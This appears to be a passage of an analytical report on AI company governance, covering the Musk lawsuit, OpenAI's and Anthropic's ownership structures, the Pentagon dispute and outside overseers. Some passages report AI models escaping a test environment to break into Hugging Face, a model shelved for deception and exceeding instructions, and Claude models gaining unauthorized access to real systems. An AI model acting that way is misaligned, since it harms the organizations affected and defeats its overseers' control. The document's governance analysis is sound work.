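Elon Musk, a cofounder and early donor who now owns a rival AI company, sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the conversion. OpenAI answered that Musk had supported earlier plans for a for-profit company and was trying to hurt a competitor.

In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyers reportedly planned to appeal.

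The verdict therefore settled a question of timing and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises, whether 26% was a fair share for the foundation, or whether the foundation really controls the company. It left the attorneys general as the outsiders best placed to enforce the mission in court.

### Swings or drift?

The main alternative to Koppell's diagnosis is that OpenAI is moving steadily toward profit rather than swinging between demands. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called this process "amoral drift" and described how it happens in companies with many small shareholders. A bidder might offer a high price for a clean company because it expects to make more money by polluting. Each shareholder has too few votes to change the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution feel little responsibility for it and sell. Directors who want to keep control anticipate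 this and adopt the dirtier strategy themselves.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts the theory to private AI companies, which do not yet have many dispersed shareholders. It argues that OpenAI protected its mission from the wrong people. The company had too little cash, so it paid employees and Microsoft partly in shares. This created "superstakeholders", who want profits and also supply something the company cannot do without. They can therefore cripple the company by leaving, which ordinary shareholders cannot do by selling their shares.

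MAD predicts repeated reversals, while drift predicts movement in one direction. OpenAI's record contains some of each:

| Date | What happened | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI accepted investors but capped their returns | Toward profit |
| November 2023 | The board dismissed Altman, who returned within days | Toward the mission, then back |
| 2024 | OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight | Toward profit |
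| 2025 | OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control but removed the cap on returns | Mixed |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training after a security incident, then resumed | Toward safety, then partly back |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved a finished model | Toward safety |

The lasting changes mostly support drift. Ebrahim adds that OpenAI once promised in its mission statement to build AI that "safely benefits humanity" without any need to generate a financial return, and that the current version drops "safely" and the line about returns. The direction of that change is consistent with drift, but Ebrahim goes too far when he concludes that the company is no longer committed to safety. The attorneys general made the mission the only permitted consideration in safety decisions, and Delaware still describes that mission as including safe development.

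OpenAI's 2025 restructuring shows that drift can be stopped partway. Two officials with no financial stake in the company made it keep a nonprofit in charge after it had proposed otherwise. This is consistent with the Harvard chapter's conclusion that people who consider AI dangerous should not leave the problem to companies' private arrangements.

OpenAI's behavior in the summer of 2026 looks more like a swing. In July it disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, around 700 AI agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. In late June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, held back some larger runs for longer,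 and restarted the biggest on August 28 under stricter requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the company was pausing only some of its work.

The organizations Koppell describes change course to satisfy a different overseer. OpenAI stopped after an accident and resumed once it had tightened its safeguards, which a company with a single, consistent overseer might also have done. The break-in is evidence of poor performance, the last of the four signs of MAD, but no public evidence links it to conflicting demands. Commercial haste or misjudgment could explain it equally well.

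### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back.

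No public evidence shows that any overseer influenced OpenAI's decision not to release Astra 6.1. The safety committee had the power to block the release and had delayed models before. But an employee gave the explanation for the decision, and the reports mention no order from the committee. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes the decision as OpenAI's own choice. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls it "seemingly unilateral" and objects that no private company should make such decisions alone.

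Shelving the model hurt OpenAI, because the news broke a day before its event for developers and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. If the company cared only about short-term profit, it would have been tempted to release the model anyway. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and Jackson saw signs that talk of safety problems was already worrying investors. OpenAI also planned to build later versions on the same base model, so it gave up less than the word "scrapped" implies. The episode is therefore only modest evidence against drift. It is also weak evidence for MAD, because nobody has identified two overseers that OpenAI was choosing between.

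### A public listing

OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026. The company said a listing "may be a while" because some plans would be easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Later that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion.

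In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and gave a different reason. "Given everything happening with safety", he said, it would be an "ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also defended OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure", saying the company must be able to make decisions that are not obviously good for shareholders. Both reasons for waiting may be sincere, but we can't tell from a decision that suits both investors and the mission which of them OpenAI would put first.

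If OpenAI listed its shares, it would add scattered shareholders, like those in Hart and Zingales's theory, to the employees and suppliers who already have leverage. Class N stock should protect the foundation from a hostile bidder, because a bidder who bought ordinary shares would not gain the right to appoint directors. But the California agreement lets the foundation's board decide whether to give up that stock, and most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to confirm that the powers of the foundation and its safety committee would survive a listing.

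## Who can hold Anthropic to account, and do their demands conflict?

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic has already gone public, a step that OpenAI postponed, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) calls the offering the biggest ever. It raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The new shareholders own part of Anthropic but have very little say in how it operates.

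### Five kinds of stock

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI has been since 2025. Anthropic's directors must balance a public benefit against other interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, defines that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In an agreement with OpenAI, two attorneys general required its directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions. Anthropic, which was never a charity, is not bound by any such agreement.

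Anthropic itself thought the duty to balance was too weak. When it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a corporation's directors. Directors of a PBC may consider the public's interests, but the public cannot make them do so. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but bystanders harmed by its product never agreed to any deal. Anthropic expected AI to harm and benefit such bystanders to an unusual degree, and thought the law did not yet account for this.

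In response, Anthropic created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees would leave ordinary business alone and focus on extreme events. For example, they could make sure that Anthropic's leaders had reason to check a new model for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

The public offering added the founders and employees to this arrangement as separate classes of voters:

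| Stock | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors |
| Class F | A company that the seven co-founders set up | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the other three directors |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| Class A | Public and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share |
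| Class N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

Only one of Anthropic's five share classes was for sale, and only Classes A and N carry a financial stake, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together, the trust and the founders can choose the whole board. But if most of the remaining founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

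The trust holds four of the seven board seats, but its majority is fragile. In early October 2026 one of those four seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

The trust also chooses directors and gives advice, but it has no authority over daily management or strategy. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit rule requiring executives to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members both owe their seats to the trust. But Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits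 on the nominations and governance committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Nasdaq usually requires independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board.

### Who can dismiss the trustees?

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Recent choices include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Paul Christiano, one of the original five, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

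A large enough supermajority of stockholders can still change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe". The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power, because Anthropic expected to have less need to experiment by then and more at stake. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which the trust's designers published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents the failsafe as a protection for stockholders.

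Outsiders can't tell how strong that protection is because Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. loops found no provision in the company's charter that would let other stockholders override the trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, reports that the trust can block important decisions under terms Anthropic has not disclosed. In 2023, Anthropic had mentioned only the trust's right to advance notice of certain major actions.

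The public offering probably changed who can use the failsafe. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, a failsafe meant to reassure investors now also protects the company's leaders from the people who are supposed to watch them.

In the filing, Anthropic tells investors that its "novel" governance structure carries risks and that directors must weigh other interests besides theirs. Mowshowitz complains that the filing still plays down the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would slow frontier AI development only if the whole industry did, and that it would lose to rivals unless its AI helped to build better AI. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold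 and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic also had $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Suppliers will expect payment regardless of the trustees' view of the next model.

### The ice cream precedent

The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, use the term mission guardians for self-appointed people empowered to override investors for the sake of a company's mission. They worry that guardians may do too much, whereas most critics of such arrangements expect them to do too little, because the company needs money and its staff own shares. A goal such as benefiting humanity is so open-ended that nobody can write a contract rewarding guardians for achieving it, and investors can't replace them. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals" who answer only to themselves.

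They find only three companies where guardians faced a sharp conflict with investors from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a separate board for the ice cream maker, controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. The directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and its "social mission", but Unilever kept control of operations and finance.

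Unilever and the directors of Ben & Jerry's settled their differences in private for about twenty years. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Counterboycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion in total, according to Fortune (2026). During the dispute Unilever's chief executive resigned and the company lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. The directors had harmed investors and also brought about the sales they wanted to stop, a combination Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

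Their evidence is thinner than the phrase suggests. Unilever's shares might have fallen for other reasons, and the directors lost because Unilever found a way around them, so one could equally conclude that they had too little power. (Fried was also an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes covered in the paper.)

Their second case is the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman. They count it as double trouble partly because they think the directors acted for the mission. But Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety.

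Fried and Reiter think Anthropic may have escaped a similar crisis because of its failsafe, which they call a "kill switch". They acknowledge that trustees whom stockholders can dismiss are less able to ruin the company, but also less able to protect the public from it. They also expect that if only one or two companies have guardians, competitors will take whatever profitable business those companies turn down.

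### Too little accountability and too many overseers

Fried and Reiter say that the trustees answer to nobody. Koppell's diagnosis is about a company that answers to too many people with incompatible ideas. Both problems can exist at once, just as a restaurant can have four inspectors who enforce contradictory rules and whom nobody can fire.

The two problems can also make each other worse. If nobody can correct an overseer, its conflict with the others can go on indefinitely. At Ben & Jerry's, each side had real power, the license fell under both "social mission" and "operations", and neither side could remove the other. In the comparison of Dutch agencies, Nanjing and ICANN, the disorder seemed most likely under these conditions. But Ben & Jerry's went through a feud and one big reversal rather than repeated swings.

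For now, Anthropic looks more like the Dutch agencies. Its founders run the company, control general votes and, on Mowshowitz's reading, can defeat the trust if the employees side with them. Everyone probably expects the founders to win a serious dispute, so the trust risks becoming symbolic. Once enough founders have left, the trust will have the larger say.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The first big test came from the US government, which was also a customer. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei a Friday deadline to lift Anthropic's restrictions on military uses of Claude or lose a $200 million contract. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to give up two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

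President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defense contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation. Relations had recovered somewhat by September, when Amodei attended a meeting at the White House and Anthropic signed an accord with the administration. Investors still had reason to worry in October, when Hoffman and colleagues put "Trump risk" in their headline about the filing.

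This was conflicting accountability in the strict sense because Anthropic could not both keep the two limits and give the department what it wanted. When the deadline came, the company chose one demand and was punished for refusing the other, rather than alternating between them. The trust was little help because it exists to protect the mission from investors and has no power over a defense secretary.

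### What METR was allowed to publish

Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

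The conflict here is within Anthropic's mission. Publishing evidence helps the public judge Anthropic, but it may also make the public less safe if every competitor sees that evidence. Secrecy also suits investors, so outsiders can't tell whether safety or commercial interest decided the matter. Anthropic let METR see more than it let METR publish, which is a compromise between the two demands rather than a swing from one to the other. This satisfies Koppell's demand for transparency only for people who trust METR.

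METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone doesn't show that.

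### A delay eleven days after the listing

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (getting AI to do what people intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved.

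A month earlier, Mowshowitz had understood the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone. The delay is a small departure from that position. Smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The halt on releases may cost Anthropic more, since customers pay for models they can use.

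Safety and commercial speed clearly conflicted here. But no overseer is known to have demanded the delay, and public shareholders, who had owned their stock for less than two weeks, had no votes to prevent it. Anthropic's leaders resolved the conflict themselves, which they had designed the voting structure to allow.

### New demands from Washington

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). In October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes safety incidents at Anthropic, which searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests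 and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

So far the investigation mostly adds another overseer, because a company can answer the FTC's questions and still honor its mission. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed. The FTC's demands could conflict with the company's mission if, for instance, the commission wanted Anthropic to keep less data about its users, which might make misuse harder to detect.

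The White House accord adds to the number of overseers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed these voluntary commitments with President Trump in September. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the six agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These commitments do not obviously conflict with what the trust, METR or the FTC wants. In line with the argument for redundancy, an auditor might catch something that METR missed, provided the two do not rely on the same documents. But each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

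### Can anyone outside say no?

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time, with those people accountable if they fail to act. At most AI developers, they argue, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but "cannot stop anything", so the growing number of overseers would not impress them. They want each developer to name the people inside and outside who can stop it, and to say whether anyone has ever used or tested that power.

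METR fits their description because it could review the evidence and criticize Anthropic, but Anthropic decided how much of that evidence to publish. The auditors under the accord may be in the same position, since the commitments Reuters describes do not give them a veto.

The government agencies fit less well. The FTC can compel testimony and take a company to court, and the Defense Department seriously harmed Anthropic's business within days of a refusal. Outsiders can therefore impose consequences as well as warn. But the FTC usually acts after consumers may already have been harmed, and the Defense Department used its power to demand fewer restrictions. Neither power gave anyone a way to stop a dangerous model before its release.

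The November delay comes closest to the kind of answer that Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for. It has a named person, a date, a number of weeks and a stop that somebody used. But that person was Anthropic's chief executive, who could also have decided to go ahead. The trustees could in principle have intervened by replacing directors, who could then have replaced him, but there is no public sign that the trustees have ever tried this.
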